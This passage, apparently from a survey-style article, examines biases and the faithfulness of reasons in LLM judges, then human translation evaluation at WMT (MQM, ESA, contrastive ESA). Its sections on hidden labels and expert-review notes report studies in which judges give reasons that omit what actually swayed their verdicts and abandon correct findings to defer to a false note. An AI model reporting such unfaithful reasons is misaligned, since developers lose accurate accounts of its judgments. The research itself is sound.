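LLM judges seem to do better when someone has decided in advance what makes an answer good. A rubric for the Lisbon prompt could require that the plan fit into one afternoon, name a specific place and stay under 60 words. A judge can assess each requirement separately, and a person can check the results. Whoever writes the rubric can also decide beforehand whether extra length is a fault.

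A reference answer helps for the same reason. When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade 20 wrong solutions to mathematics problems, it accepted 14 with the ordinary prompt, but only three when it first solved each problem separately and then used its own solution as a reference. For longer writing tasks, *RAVEL* (2026) reports that a judge with a rubric and a reference matched trained annotators' preferences in 88% to 92% of pairs, and that the reference contributed most. In *GroupToM-Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning about groups of people, GPT-5's rubric scores for 100 answers correlated at 0.76 with experts' scores.

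However, naming a criterion isn't enough to make LLM judges agree with people. In the study by He and colleagues, the three current models rated summaries of Java code for "conciseness" and reached alphas of only −0.01 to 0.24 with the human median, while people reached 0.56. Each judge has to decide how short is short enough, which wouldn't be necessary with a stated limit such as 60 words.

Narrow questions also have a drawback, because whoever writes the rubric has to foresee what could go wrong. Few people would include a criterion about rivers for a question about a free afternoon. A general criterion such as "contains no factual errors" would cover a mistake about the Douro, but the judge would have to find it without help.

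## Experiments on whether a judge's reasons explain its verdict

An LLM judge might praise the "fuller plan" in answer B from the Lisbon example when it actually chose B because of its position. To detect this, a researcher changes only one thing that shouldn't affect which answer is better, such as the order of the answers or a label naming the author. If the verdict changes more than it does between identical runs, that thing influenced the verdict. The researcher then checks whether the judge's stated reason mentions it. If it doesn't, the reason is incomplete, even if it sounds sensible.

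A judge's reason can be faithful without being true. If a judge rejected answer A because the judge mistakenly believed that Alfama is in Porto, then "Alfama is not in Lisbon" would be false but would still faithfully explain the verdict.

### Order, length and a judge's own answers

In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026), four judges compared summaries of 200 recent Guardian science articles. Four models wrote the summaries, giving 1,200 pairs, and each judge saw every pair in both orders. When the judges had to pick a winner, reversing the order changed the preferred summary in about 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120B and in up to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

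Which position the judges favoured depended on the prompt's layout. With the article above the summaries, DeepSeek chose whichever summary came first for 52% of pairs and whichever came second for 1%. With the article below the summaries, it chose the first for 7% and the second for 26%. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article, so a faithful explanation of those verdicts would have to include the summary's position.

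Position bias can look much smaller under another measure. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench and measured how far each judge's share of first-position choices was from one half. The difference was 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.083 for GPT-5.4 and 0.192 for the small Qwen 3 8B. But if a judge favors the first position on some pairs and the second on others, the two biases cancel out in this measure. In the study by Zarei and colleagues, GPT-5-mini chose the first summary in both orders for 15.4% of pairs and the second in both orders for 11.7%. The order therefore decided the verdict in 27% of pairs, but GPT-5-mini's bias by Norman and colleagues' measure would be only 0.019.

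The same judge can also behave differently on different material. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a net bias of 0.041 on MT-Bench. On a set of summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) found 908 pairs in which the order affected Haiku's verdict. Haiku chose the summary shown second in both orders for 794 of those pairs, and the summary shown first in both orders for one.

Kreutzer and colleagues compared Aya Expanse 8B with Qwen2.5 7B while varying the order of the answers, the wording of the judge's instructions, and the judge itself (GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro). They report that order and wording alone produced significantly different win rates, so an evaluator could manipulate the result by choosing a favorable order and wording. They recommend publishing the exact instructions with the answers and scores. They did not examine the judges' reasons for their verdicts.

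The evidence on length conflicts. In the Guardian study, the longer summary won 74% of the decided pairs, even though winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. After the models revised their summaries to meet a target length, the longer summary's share fell to 57%. Revision can also change the content, so this doesn't test length alone. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict for any of their 21 judges, with every value below 0.011. That is surprisingly low, because longer answers are often more complete, so even a judge with no preference for length should choose them a little more often.

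Self-preference is harder to measure, because a judge may favour its own model's answers when they are in fact better. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked answers to medical questions, including their own. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. They were all ranking the same answer, so its quality doesn't explain the gap. Zarei and colleagues, by contrast, found no overall self-preference in GPT-OSS-120B, the only model that both wrote and judged summaries in their study.

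Even a clear gap need not mean that a judge favours an answer because it is its own, since a model that treats a wrong dose as correct will write that dose and then approve it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore proposes a stricter comparison, which measures how much more often a judge prefers its own wrong answer than a similarly wrong answer from an equally capable model. The medical study's comparison with other judges doesn't rule out the possibility that a judge repeats its own mistakes in this way. If it does, "correct dose" is medically wrong as a reason but may still be why the judge chose the answer.

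### Labels that change verdicts but not reasons

In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash judge 100 pairs of explanations from Reddit and 100 pairs of short stories. They added a sentence about each text, for example that one "was written recently (in 2025)" and the other "was written a long time ago (in 1950)", and then swapped these labels. GPT-4o chose the first explanation in 72% of pairs when it was labelled as written in 2025, but in only 42% when it was labelled as written in 1950. No label appeared in the reasons either judge gave, which instead cited qualities such as clarity and completeness.

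A shift of 30 percentage points means that the labels determined the verdict in at least 30% of pairs. Faithful reasons would have mentioned the date at least that often.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. These examples show how much the results varied.

| Label | Judge | Texts | Shift in verdicts (points) | Reasons that mention the label |
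|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Claude 3 Haiku | Stories | 71 | 0% |
| Date | Qwen3 235B | Explanations | 32 | 57% |
| Education | Qwen3 235B | Stories | 74 | 13% |
| Ethnicity | Qwen3 235B | Explanations | −3 | 46% |
| Gender | GPT-4o | Explanations | 2 | 0% |

The date appeared in Qwen3's reasons often enough to account for its shift on explanations, but education appeared far too rarely to account for its shift on stories. The ethnicity label appeared often, even though it had almost no net effect on Qwen3's choices. Counting the causes named in these reasons would therefore miss some real causes and include others that hardly mattered.

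The judges were older models, and the prompt asked them to choose before giving a reason, so the written reason could not have influenced the choice. Some labels may also be relevant. For example, a 1950 explanation of a scientific question could well be out of date, which would justify preferring the newer one, but would not justify omitting the date from the reason.

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) found a related problem in judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files before deciding whether an AI agent had completed a task. An independent automatic check supplied the right answer. When the researchers added one sentence falsely stating that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict to the judge's, up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts were overturned. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows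 of a database had been copied but still failed the agent.

Brown and colleagues had another language model compare the runs with and without the note. It classified 67% to 75% of the two Claude judges' harmful changes as cases where the judge, Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.7, had investigated and written down the correct conclusion before deferring to the note. The full record of such a run shows where the verdict departs from the findings, but a one-sentence reason might not.

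The content of the note affected Sonnet's assessment more than its presence did. A statement that the agent had made a certain kind of error moved the assessment much more than a request to check for it. A note that named a source but made no claim had about as much effect as irrelevant text of the same length.

### Labels on equivalent summaries

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) measured changes in both verdicts and explanations. For most of its tests, one LLM wrote two paraphrased summaries of the same document, so neither should have been better. Two people checked 100 of these pairs; one called 94 of them ties and the other called 92 ties.

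Five small judges, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, compared 1,000 pairs of summaries under several conditions. In the blind condition, the summaries had no labels. The "true" labels attributed summary 1 to an LLM and summary 2 to an older program that extracts sentences, although an LLM had written both in these tests. Flipped labels swapped the two descriptions, and placebo labels were credible-looking badges with no useful information. In a final condition, the judge saw flipped labels and gave a verdict, then saw the "true" labels and could revise it.

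The table shows how often each judge preferred summary 1 when the judge gave only a verdict and a short explanation. The judges could declare a tie but never did in these conditions.

| Judge | No labels | "True" labels | Flipped labels | Placebo labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 54% | 100% | 80% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47% | 86% | 76% | 68% |
| Mistral 7B | 55% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
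| Qwen2.5 7B | 46% | 75% | 75% | 23% |
| Zephyr 7B | 51% | 100% | 100% | 92% |

Labels clearly changed the verdicts. All five judges moved towards summary 1 when the labels were flipped, and four did so even with placebo labels. If the judges had preferred summaries with an LLM label, flipped labels should have pushed them towards summary 2, so the table doesn't show such a preference. Adding any label seems instead to have strengthened a preference for the first position, though the experiment doesn't identify why.

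The revisions are equally hard to attribute to the content of the labels. Mistral chose summary 1 every time with both the "true" and the flipped labels, but when the "true" labels replaced the flipped ones, it changed its verdict in 76% of cases. The correction itself may have prompted these changes.

Tapwal and colleagues summarise the effect on verdicts with a ratio:

label anchoring = L / (L + O + T)

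L is the increase in the share of verdicts for the summary that the label favours, O is the increase for the other summary, and T is the increase in ties. Decreases count as zero. With "true" labels, Gemma's preference for summary 1 rose from 54% to 100%, so L is 0.46, O and T are zero, and the ratio is 1. But the ratio doesn't reflect the size of the change. Under a more careful procedure, Qwen had an L of 0.010 and an O of 0.003, which gives a ratio of 0.77 although its verdicts had hardly changed.

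The evidence about explanations is weaker. Tapwal and colleagues compared the judges' explanations with and without labels in cases where the verdict stayed the same. They measured the distance between numerical representations of the texts' meaning as (1 − cosine similarity)/2, which is 0 for identical texts and would be about 0.5 for unrelated ones. They report average distances of 0.75 to 0.81 and conclude that the judges substantially rewrote their explanations. But two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries should be much closer than unrelated texts, so these figures are hard to reconcile with the formula.

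On a second measure, an explanation scores 1 if its wording is closer to a description of the favoured label and 0 if it is closer to the other label. Mistral had the highest average, about 0.43, and three judges averaged between 0 and 0.10. An even split would give 0.5, so these scores don't show that explanations leaned towards the favoured label. To show that, the researchers would need to apply the same measure to explanations written without labels and compare the scores.

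Tests that altered the summaries themselves provide better evidence about reasons. Tapwal and colleagues padded one summary with redundant words, or rewrote it in a more confident tone without changing the facts. Either change moved about 4% to 11% of the simple verdicts towards the altered summary. Language matching the change appeared in 30% to 55% of explanations in the padding test and 48% to 67% in the confidence test. A judge can thus describe padding as "detail", which sounds like a merit. The study gives no margins of error, and its judges are small models, far weaker than the current leading ones.

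### Changing what the reason cites

A researcher can also alter the feature the judge cited, such as the custard tart in answer B, and see whether the verdict changes.

Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, tested whether models' legal decisions depend on the law they cite. When seven open-weight models had to name the statute or precedent behind a decision, they named the correct one in at least two thirds of their answers. The researchers then replaced that authority in the prompt with an unrelated one and kept the facts of the case the same. On one benchmark of US court cases, the decision changed at most 21.7% of the time. On two others, of cases from the European Court of Human Rights and the US Supreme Court, it changed 30% to 77% of the time. So a model can name the right law even when its decision doesn't depend on that law being in the prompt.

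If a decision stays the same after its stated reason is removed, the reason may still be faithful, because another reason may be enough for the same decision. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a family applying for public housing in the United States whose assets are above the limit and who also own a suitable home, either of which bars admission. A language model correctly explains that the assets are too high, but the family would still be rejected after reducing them. Likewise, a judge might reject an answer both for a factual error and for missing half the question, when either flaw would be enough. Correcting only the error wouldn't change the verdict, even though the error was part of the cause. A good experiment therefore changes the possible causes together as well as one at a time.

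### Why a plausible reason is weak evidence

In *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, Wang (2026) distinguishes between predicting a decision, giving a plausible rationale for it, and explaining what produced it. Wang writes about LLMs that explain people's choices, so the argument applies to LLM judges only by analogy.

One program could predict choices from superficial patterns, and a second could add a convincing reason to each prediction. Together they would do well on tests of accuracy and plausibility, even though the second program had no information about how the choices were made. Passing those tests therefore can't show that a reason explains a choice. Wang cites an experiment in which people also gave convincing reasons for choices that the experimenters had secretly switched.

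Unlike Wang's second program, an LLM judge explains its own verdict, so its reasons could draw on whatever led to that verdict. That makes faithful reasons possible, but GPT-4o's failure to mention the dates shows that they aren't automatic.

A plausible reason still has some value as evidence. "B offers a fuller plan" describes a real difference between the answers that could have affected the verdict, and a researcher can test whether it did. Wang accepts this and would credit the model with suggesting a hypothesis.

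A judge's reason would deserve more credit only if it passed a test that a plausible explanation made up afterwards would fail. For the Lisbon verdict, a researcher could show a second model the two answers, tell it that B won, and ask why. If it also writes "fuller plan", the wording of the judge's reason is no evidence that the judge has special access to how it reached its verdict. The researcher could then cut B down to a single suggestion and see whether the judge's verdict changes as its reason implies. If it does, that would support the reason for that judge on that kind of prompt, and Wang warns against claiming more.

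With open-weight judges, researchers can also examine the model's internal activity. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) trained small predictors on a few dozen internal features of two judges. In seven of eight cases, these predicted experts' ratings better than the judges' own scores did. But a judge can contain information that doesn't affect its verdict, and *Opening LLM Judges* (2026), which studied 64 judges, leaves open whether they use the information that such predictors recover. It also found that altering some internal components changed the verdicts, which is better evidence of what causes a verdict than a judge's written reason.

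### What an unfaithful reason is good for

Many readers don't need to know what caused a verdict. Suppose a judge prefers A only because it came first, but writes that B puts Belém Tower on the wrong river. A developer can check a map and correct B. The reason doesn't explain the verdict, but it identifies a real difference between the answers and a fault in B. This is a strong argument for keeping written reasons, and none of the experiments on hidden labels weakens it.

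Testing a judge's reasons works best for one answer at a time. A judge that favours its own model could list only the faults in its rivals' answers, and every fault might be real. A developer who counted them would conclude that the rivals make more mistakes, when the judge had left out its own model's mistakes.

Fixing a correctly identified fault may also not be enough to change the verdict. Arunkumar V examined nearly 18,000 explanations that gave at least one complete, correct ground for refusing a request. In 37% of them, the person would still have been refused after changing everything the explanation cited. LLM judges asked whether the reasons were correct approved nearly all the explanations, but a strong judge did detect the problem when asked whether acting on the explanation would work.

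Reasons about taste are less useful than reasons about facts. *JudgeProfile* (2026) describes a case where seven people all agreed that answer A was more cautious and answer B more direct, but two preferred A and five preferred B. The 21 LLM judges split 8 to 13. A judge that cites B's directness is right about the difference, but a developer can't tell from that reason whether to make the next answer more direct.

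### Criteria, checklists and reasons before the verdict

If a judge writes its reasons first, they can at least influence the verdict. Zarei and colleagues tested this with judges that compared summaries separately on consistency, informativeness, coherence and fluency. In some runs, the judge first wrote an analysis of the summaries under each criterion. In some, it could answer "Equal" instead of picking a winner. The table shows how often the verdict changed with the order for three of the eight combinations of judge and layout, including changes between a winner and "Equal".

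| Judge and layout | Neither | "Equal" only | Analysis only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, summaries first | 82.2% | 61.1% | 63.2% | 36.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, article first | 40.3% | 32.1% | 26.7% | 18.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, summaries first | 37.5% | 48.0% | 30.9% | 13.0% |

Using both measures gave the most stable verdicts in all eight combinations, but largely because the judges answered "Equal" in both orders in 51% to 67% of comparisons. They named the same winner both times in only 9% to 29%. No people rated these summaries, so it isn't known whether the ties were right. Informativeness was still the least stable criterion with both measures, and a median of 43% of its verdicts depended on the order, compared with 4% for fluency. To judge informativeness, a judge has to work out which facts each summary keeps and how much they matter.

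When the judges had to choose a winner and wrote no analysis, dividing the verdict into criteria made it less stable in seven of the eight combinations.

Tapwal and colleagues went further and made the judges collect evidence before scoring. The judges wrote notes under each criterion with quotations from the texts, could not change them afterwards, and had to base their scores on them. Labels then had almost no effect on the verdicts. Without labels, the judges called 82% to 94% of pairs a tie, which is reasonable for equivalent summaries. A test on equivalent pairs can't show whether judges using this method would pick a winner when one summary is better.

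A simpler prompt that only listed the criteria protected the judges much less. With "true" labels, they chose summary 1 in 66% to 92% of cases. The paper describes this method as reasoning before the verdict, but its printed prompt asks for the verdict first, so the experiment is a poor test of whether reasons written beforehand help. The Claude judges in the study by Brown and colleagues show that reaching a correct conclusion beforehand doesn't guarantee a matching verdict.

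Giving a judge a rubric doesn't guarantee that it will follow it. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) gave Qwen3 judges an explicit criterion for each comparison, and they were less accurate when the criterion favoured the answer that most people liked less. For example, if a user asks for one quick idea in Lisbon, a judge may still prefer the fuller plan. Rubrics may not remove favouritism either. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work by Pombal and others in which judges with rubrics still preferred models from their own family.

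A checklist can fully explain a verdict in a way that a rubric can't if it leaves the overall verdict to the judge. Suppose the judge answers yes or no to each of three requirements for the Lisbon plans, and a program picks the plan with more yes answers. If A gets three and B gets two, the count completely explains why A won, because the program used nothing else. The judge could still have answered an item for a bad reason, such as a label or the plan's position, but a person can check each item.

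## How professional annotators evaluate translations

In some translation evaluations, a professional marks each error in a translation, and a program adds up the errors to determine which translation is better. The largest annual evaluation of translation systems now mostly uses a simpler method, in which annotators still mark errors but no longer classify them.

Professional annotators evaluate translations at WMT, which began as a workshop in 2006 and is now the Conference on Machine Translation. Every year, systems from universities and companies translate the same new texts, and people judge the results.

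### From rankings to scores out of 100

WMT's annotators used to see several translations of a sentence side by side and rank them from best to worst, a task similar to an Arena battle. Researchers combined these rankings by averaging each system's ranks or by using statistical models such as TrueSkill, which resembles the Bradley–Terry model. WMT still used ranking in 2016.

*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) describes several drawbacks of ranking translations. A system's average rank depends on which other systems it is compared with. Suppose system X is better than system Y, but annotators mostly see X beside two excellent systems and Y beside two poor ones. X will often come third and Y first, so Y gets the better average. A statistical model can correct for this, but its estimates of each system's strength are harder to interpret than a plain average. Ranks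 also don't show how good a translation is, since the best of five unusable translations still comes first.

Ranking is also hard to apply to whole documents, because with 20 systems an annotator would have to compare 20 versions of every page. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* that annotators in WMT's 2013 ranking judged sentences without the surrounding document. This hides some errors. For example, the right German word for "it" can depend on a noun in an earlier sentence.

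WMT then moved to Direct Assessment, in which an annotator reads one translation at a time and scores it from 0 to 100. A system's result is its average score, which doesn't depend on the other systems in the comparison. But each annotator has to decide what the scores mean, so a strict annotator may give 70 where a lenient one gives 85. *Error Span Annotation* describes overall scores as quick and suitable for translators of any level, but less reliable than classifying the errors.

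### How MQM classifies errors

Arle Lommel and others proposed Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) in 2014, and a team led by Markus Freitag refined it in 2021. The annotator reads each passage in context, marks the words containing each error, chooses the error's category from a two-level list and rates it as major or minor. A major error significantly changes the meaning of the source, while a minor error is noticeable but does not.

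| Group | Examples of categories |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Mistranslation, omission, addition, untranslated text |
| Fluency | Grammar, spelling, punctuation, register |
| Terminology | Inappropriate for context, inconsistent use |
| Style | Awkward |
| Local conventions | Format of dates, names or currencies |

A program then calculates the score. With the standard weights, which Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, take from Freitag's team, the formula is

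penalty = 5 × major errors + 1 × minor errors + 0.1 × minor punctuation errors

where punctuation errors count only in the last term. A translation without errors scores 0, and a system's score is its average penalty per segment (a sentence or a short passage).

Song and colleagues give an example from a Chinese news report about tourism in Singapore. One translation called the COVID-19 pandemic the "new crown epidemic", a word-for-word rendering of the Chinese name. The annotator marked this as a major mistranslation and also found a minor grammar error, for a total penalty of 6. The other translation scored better, with a penalty of 3 for two minor style errors and one minor accuracy error.

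The weights are a convention. Six awkward phrases cost more than one wrong date, although many readers would rather have the awkward phrases.

*Error Span Annotation* proposed ESA as a compromise partly because MQM needs experts, who may be scarce for some languages. ESA keeps MQM's two severities, drops its categories and adds a score from 0 to 100 for the whole segment. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) expect these scores to be more robust than Direct Assessment scores, because the annotator has just looked for errors and still sees them highlighted.

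### One sentence under three protocols

Suppose a Portuguese museum's website says, "Às segundas-feiras o museu está fechado, mas os jardins continuam abertos" ("The museum is closed on Mondays, but the gardens stay open"). A system translates it as "On Tuesdays the museum is closed, but the gardens continue open." The table shows what an annotator might record.

| Protocol | Errors marked | Score |
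|---|---|---|
| Direct Assessment | None | 55 out of 100 |
| MQM | "Tuesdays": major, accuracy/mistranslation; "continue open": minor, style/awkward | Penalty of 6 |
| ESA | "Tuesdays": major; "continue open": minor | 50 out of 100 |

The Direct Assessment score of 55 shows the developer that something is wrong, but a translation that left out the gardens could have scored the same. With ESA, the developer can go straight to "Tuesdays", where anyone who reads Portuguese will see the problem. Checking thousands of marks this way takes much longer. With MQM's categories, the developer can count errors by type and see, for example, whether one system makes more mistranslations and another more grammar errors.

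As with a checklist, the marks and weights fully explain an MQM score, so someone who disagrees with the penalty of 6 can dispute a particular mark or weight. An ESA annotator chooses the score separately from the marks. A second annotator could mark the same two errors and still give the sentence 70, perhaps because the rest reads well, and nobody would know why the scores differed. Like an LLM judge's stated reasons, the marks in ESA may therefore not account for the whole verdict.

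WMT (2025) published a real ESA record as an example. It contains an English sentence, its Icelandic translation and a score of 41, and it marks a major error at characters 1 to 14 and a minor error at 26 to 51. A developer who can't read Icelandic can see where the errors are, but not what is wrong.

### Why annotators now see several translations again

When annotators score one translation at a time, they may mark a mistake in one system's translation and miss the same mistake in another's. The annotations then show a difference between the systems that doesn't exist.

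Song and colleagues tested whether showing two translations together would help. They used news texts from WMT's 2023 evaluation, translated from Chinese to English and English to German. For each language pair, they compared five pairs of systems with similar scores on an automatic quality metric, so most comparisons were difficult. Three professional translators annotated each translation in three ways: with ordinary MQM, with MQM on two translations side by side, and by simply choosing the better translation or a tie.

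The table shows how much annotators agreed on which translation was better, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, and how consistently each annotator marked an error that occurred in both translations.

| Method | Agreement, Chinese–English | Agreement, English–German | Consistency, Chinese–English | Consistency, English–German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MQM | 0.22 | 0.23 | 27% | 45% |
| Side-by-side MQM | 0.25 | 0.36 | 68% | 79% |
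| Choosing the better one | 0.24 | 0.24 | – | – |

The improvement in consistency is the more important result for explaining differences, because under ordinary MQM many apparent differences between two systems must come from annotators marking errors unevenly. Consistency also rose by about 20 percentage points for systems that had not appeared side by side. Song and colleagues suggest that annotators who had compared translations became more aware of errors in general. The same people annotated the same translations under every method, so memory may also have contributed.

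Side-by-side MQM took about 20% longer per translation than ordinary MQM. Choosing the better translation took about 60% less time and produced stable rankings of systems, but it was worse at detecting small differences in quality and did not record errors. A company that only wants to pick a system could reasonably use the faster method.

Contrastive ESA, or cESA, extends the side-by-side approach to more than two translations. Annotators see several translations of a document in parallel columns, mark major and minor errors, and give each translation its own score. They can change earlier annotations. Scores come in steps of five, and descriptions define what they mean. For example, a score from 65 to 80 means the translation conveys nearly all of the meaning and needs only light proofreading. Because every score uses this fixed scale, the systems can be ranked by a simple average, which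 avoids the main difficulty with WMT's old rankings.

Zouhar and colleagues expected the parallel display to help annotators because finding an error in one translation makes it easier to notice in another, and seeing several translations gives a better sense of what is achievable. Annotators also have to read the source only once.

Researchers tested cESA on English–Japanese translations of 97 segments from WMT's 2025 evaluation, drawn from news, social media posts and short videos. Nine systems and a human translator supplied the translations, and the researchers added duplicates to check whether annotators scored the same text consistently. The annotators were professional translators, who saw one, two, three or four translations at a time. Each annotator saw a given document under only one of these conditions.

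| Translations shown at once | Seconds per segment | Difference between annotators (points) | Difference when the same annotator scored twice (points) | Errors marked per segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 9.7 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 14.1 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 | 10.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 | 8.4 | 1.6 |

Annotators needed 31% less time per segment when they saw three translations on the screen instead of one. The average difference between annotators' scores also fell from 20 points to 17, but each annotator's own scores were no more consistent. Time per segment fell from 81 to 43 seconds for news and from 100 to 71 seconds for videos. For social media, it stayed at about 55 seconds with three translations, although showing two or four did save time.

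Annotators marked fewer errors when they saw several translations at once, which is surprising if the parallel display helps them find errors. Perhaps they stopped marking doubtful cases when they saw that every system had made the same choice, or they read each translation less carefully. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because nobody established which errors the translations actually contained. If the annotators were less careful, they saved some of the time by missing errors.

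The 31% saving was measured against cESA showing a single translation, not against ordinary ESA. In a smaller test with other annotators, single-translation cESA took about 11% longer than ordinary ESA (167 seconds against 151). Annotators using it marked more errors, 3.5 per segment against 2.8, and differed from each other by 13.4 points instead of 15.9. If both results held for the same annotators, cESA with three translations would take roughly a quarter less time than ordinary ESA.

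Showing translations together could again make each one's score depend on the others. Zouhar and colleagues found that this effect was small. A stronger translation on the same screen lowered a score by about half a point on average, and position on the screen made very little difference. The systems shown together were also chosen at random, so no system always appeared beside strong ones. Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing three translations at once, which is about as many as the annotators said they could manage.

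### What WMT found in 2025 and 2026

In WMT's 2025 evaluation, human annotators judged translations in 16 language pairs, using ESA for 14 and MQM for two. The organisers first used an automatic ranking to reduce the field to about 18 systems per language pair. They then chose the half of the texts on which the systems' translations differed most, since near-identical translations would give little evidence of which system was better.

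Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group for 14 of the 16 language pairs, where a group contains systems that the annotators' scores could not reliably separate. Professional human translations were in the top group for only six of the 15 pairs that had them. Kocmi and colleagues note that the human translations' results may partly reflect the annotators' taste in style or wording, and that these translations don't go through the usual checks for published or legal translations.

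When annotators don't record error categories, it is harder to count how often a particular error occurs, as the results for Egyptian Arabic show. GPT-4.1 averaged 77.0, but several systems that did well in other languages averaged below 4. This was mainly because many systems had written Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety, instead of Egyptian Arabic. ESA annotators give a translation in the wrong language or variety a score of 0 and mark the entire text as a single major error. Almaghout and colleagues therefore had to estimate how often this happened by searching for translations with exactly one marked error and a score of 0, which gave about 60%. With an MQM category for this error, they could have counted these cases directly.

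WMT (2026) announced that people would evaluate every system submitted in 2026, except obviously broken ones, and would see translations side by side. The organisers planned to use "dynamic sampling", deciding during the evaluation which translations to annotate next, instead of excluding weak systems based on an automatic ranking. The annotation software that WMT used, which Zouhar and Kocmi (2026) describe in *Pearmut*, includes one such method. It directs more of the annotators' work to the systems that are doing best, much as Arena has concentrated votes on closely matched models. In its description of a related task, WMT (2026) calls the human scores contrastive ESA scores.

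Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *In the Blind*, counted 102,060 annotated items and 561,481 error spans in the released data, which cover 48 systems. About 49% of the errors were major and 51% minor. The data format has a field for each error's category, but it is always empty.

Categories would have been especially useful in 2026, because the systems also had to follow instructions about tone, terminology and file format. WMT announced that failing to follow an instruction would count as a translation error. A marked phrase might therefore be a mistranslation or a correct translation that ignores a required glossary. A researcher can tell which by reading the text and the instruction, but can't count each kind of error across half a million spans without classifying them first.

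Kanojia and colleagues also showed that the ranking depends on how the scores are averaged. Their own entry, machine translations that a program selected using automatic metrics, scored 75.8 and came 13th of 44 systems when every segment counted equally. When every document counted equally, it scored 67.4 and came 20th, while machine translations that people had corrected rose from eighth to second. The rankings changed because a spoken document has one segment and a software document has up to 37. Spoken documents made up 20% of the entry's segments but 66% of its documents, and its translations of speech were particularly weak.

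Neither average is wrong, but a single rank doesn't show which one was used. The ranks are also only a rough guide because annotators judged different systems on different sets of texts. To compare two systems directly, Kanojia and colleagues used only segments or documents that annotators had scored for both.

### How often professionals disagree

Professional annotators often disagree about where the errors in a translation are, even though marking errors looks more objective than voting. Almaghout and colleagues measured agreement between annotators with F1, which is twice the number of matching marks divided by the total number of marks from both annotators. They counted two marks as matching if they overlapped by at least one character. If two annotators each mark four errors and two of their marks match, F1 is 4/8, or 0.5.

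The table gives their results for two sets of human annotations. In all but the first and last rows, the annotators also had to choose the same severity or category.

| What had to match | WMT 2023, MQM | WMT 2025, ESA |
|---|---|---|
| Location only | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Major error | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Minor error | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Mistranslation | 0.37 | – |
| Awkward style | 0.19 | – |
| Grammar | 0.18 | – |
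| Segment has no errors | 0.10 | 0.47 |

The two columns cover different texts and languages, so they don't show that MQM is more reliable than ESA. In both, roughly half of one annotator's marks matched none of another's, even under this generous definition of a match. Annotators agreed even less on the type of error. MQM's categories are the most informative part of the record for a developer, but one annotator's label of "awkward" is weak evidence that another professional would object to the same phrase for the same reason.

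Scores for the same translation also vary. For nearly all language pairs and types of text in the 2025 data, Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was below 0.667, a common minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions. Almaghout and colleagues caution that this threshold may be unrealistic for such a subjective task. On a separate set of web texts, agreement was close to zero or negative for translations from English into Hindi and Thai, which suggests a problem with one of the two rounds of annotation.

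High agreement can also be misleading. Kocmi and colleagues report how closely annotators' scores correlated on texts that all annotators for a language pair had judged. These examples are for translations from English.

| Target language | Annotators | Seconds per segment | Errors marked per segment | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Arabic | 3 | 40.3 | 1.7 | 0.96 |
| Icelandic | 5 | 62.0 | 4.9 | 0.69 |
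| Ukrainian | 2 | 23.0 | 1.1 | 0.64 |
| Russian | 6 | 68.3 | 2.7 | 0.36 |
| Japanese | 40 | 89.2 | 1.2 | 0.28 |
| Chinese | 39 | 96.2 | 2.0 | 0.23 |
| Maasai | 4 | 56.9 | 1.4 | 0.17 |

The figure for Egyptian Arabic is so high because annotators could easily recognise the wrong variety and give it 0. The differences between other languages probably also depend on how much the translations varied in quality, because annotators can agree more easily on the order of a very bad and a very good translation than on the order of two good ones. Average system scores ranged from about 10 to 78 for Icelandic, but only from about 70 to 88 for Chinese.

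The results for Maasai, a language spoken in Kenya and Tanzania, are more worrying. The professional human translation averaged only 9.6 out of 100, slightly below the best machine translation at 9.8. Either the human translation was very poor or the annotators' scores were unreliable, and the correlation of 0.17 gives little reason to trust the scores.

Annotators' disagreement over single segments matters less for a ranking, for the same reason that an LLM judge can be wrong about many battles and still order the models correctly. An annotator's strictness doesn't change the order if it applies equally to every system. Giving all translations of a document to the same annotators, as Song and colleagues did, helps keep strictness equal across systems.

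Even so, a different group of annotators can pick a different winner. In WMT's official English–Japanese results for 2025, the human translation came first with 89.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro second with 85.8. In the cESA experiment, which reused some of the same material, Gemini ranked above the human translation, which came third at best, however many translations the annotators saw at once. The official evaluation also included fiction, which may explain some of the difference.

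### What detailed annotation costs

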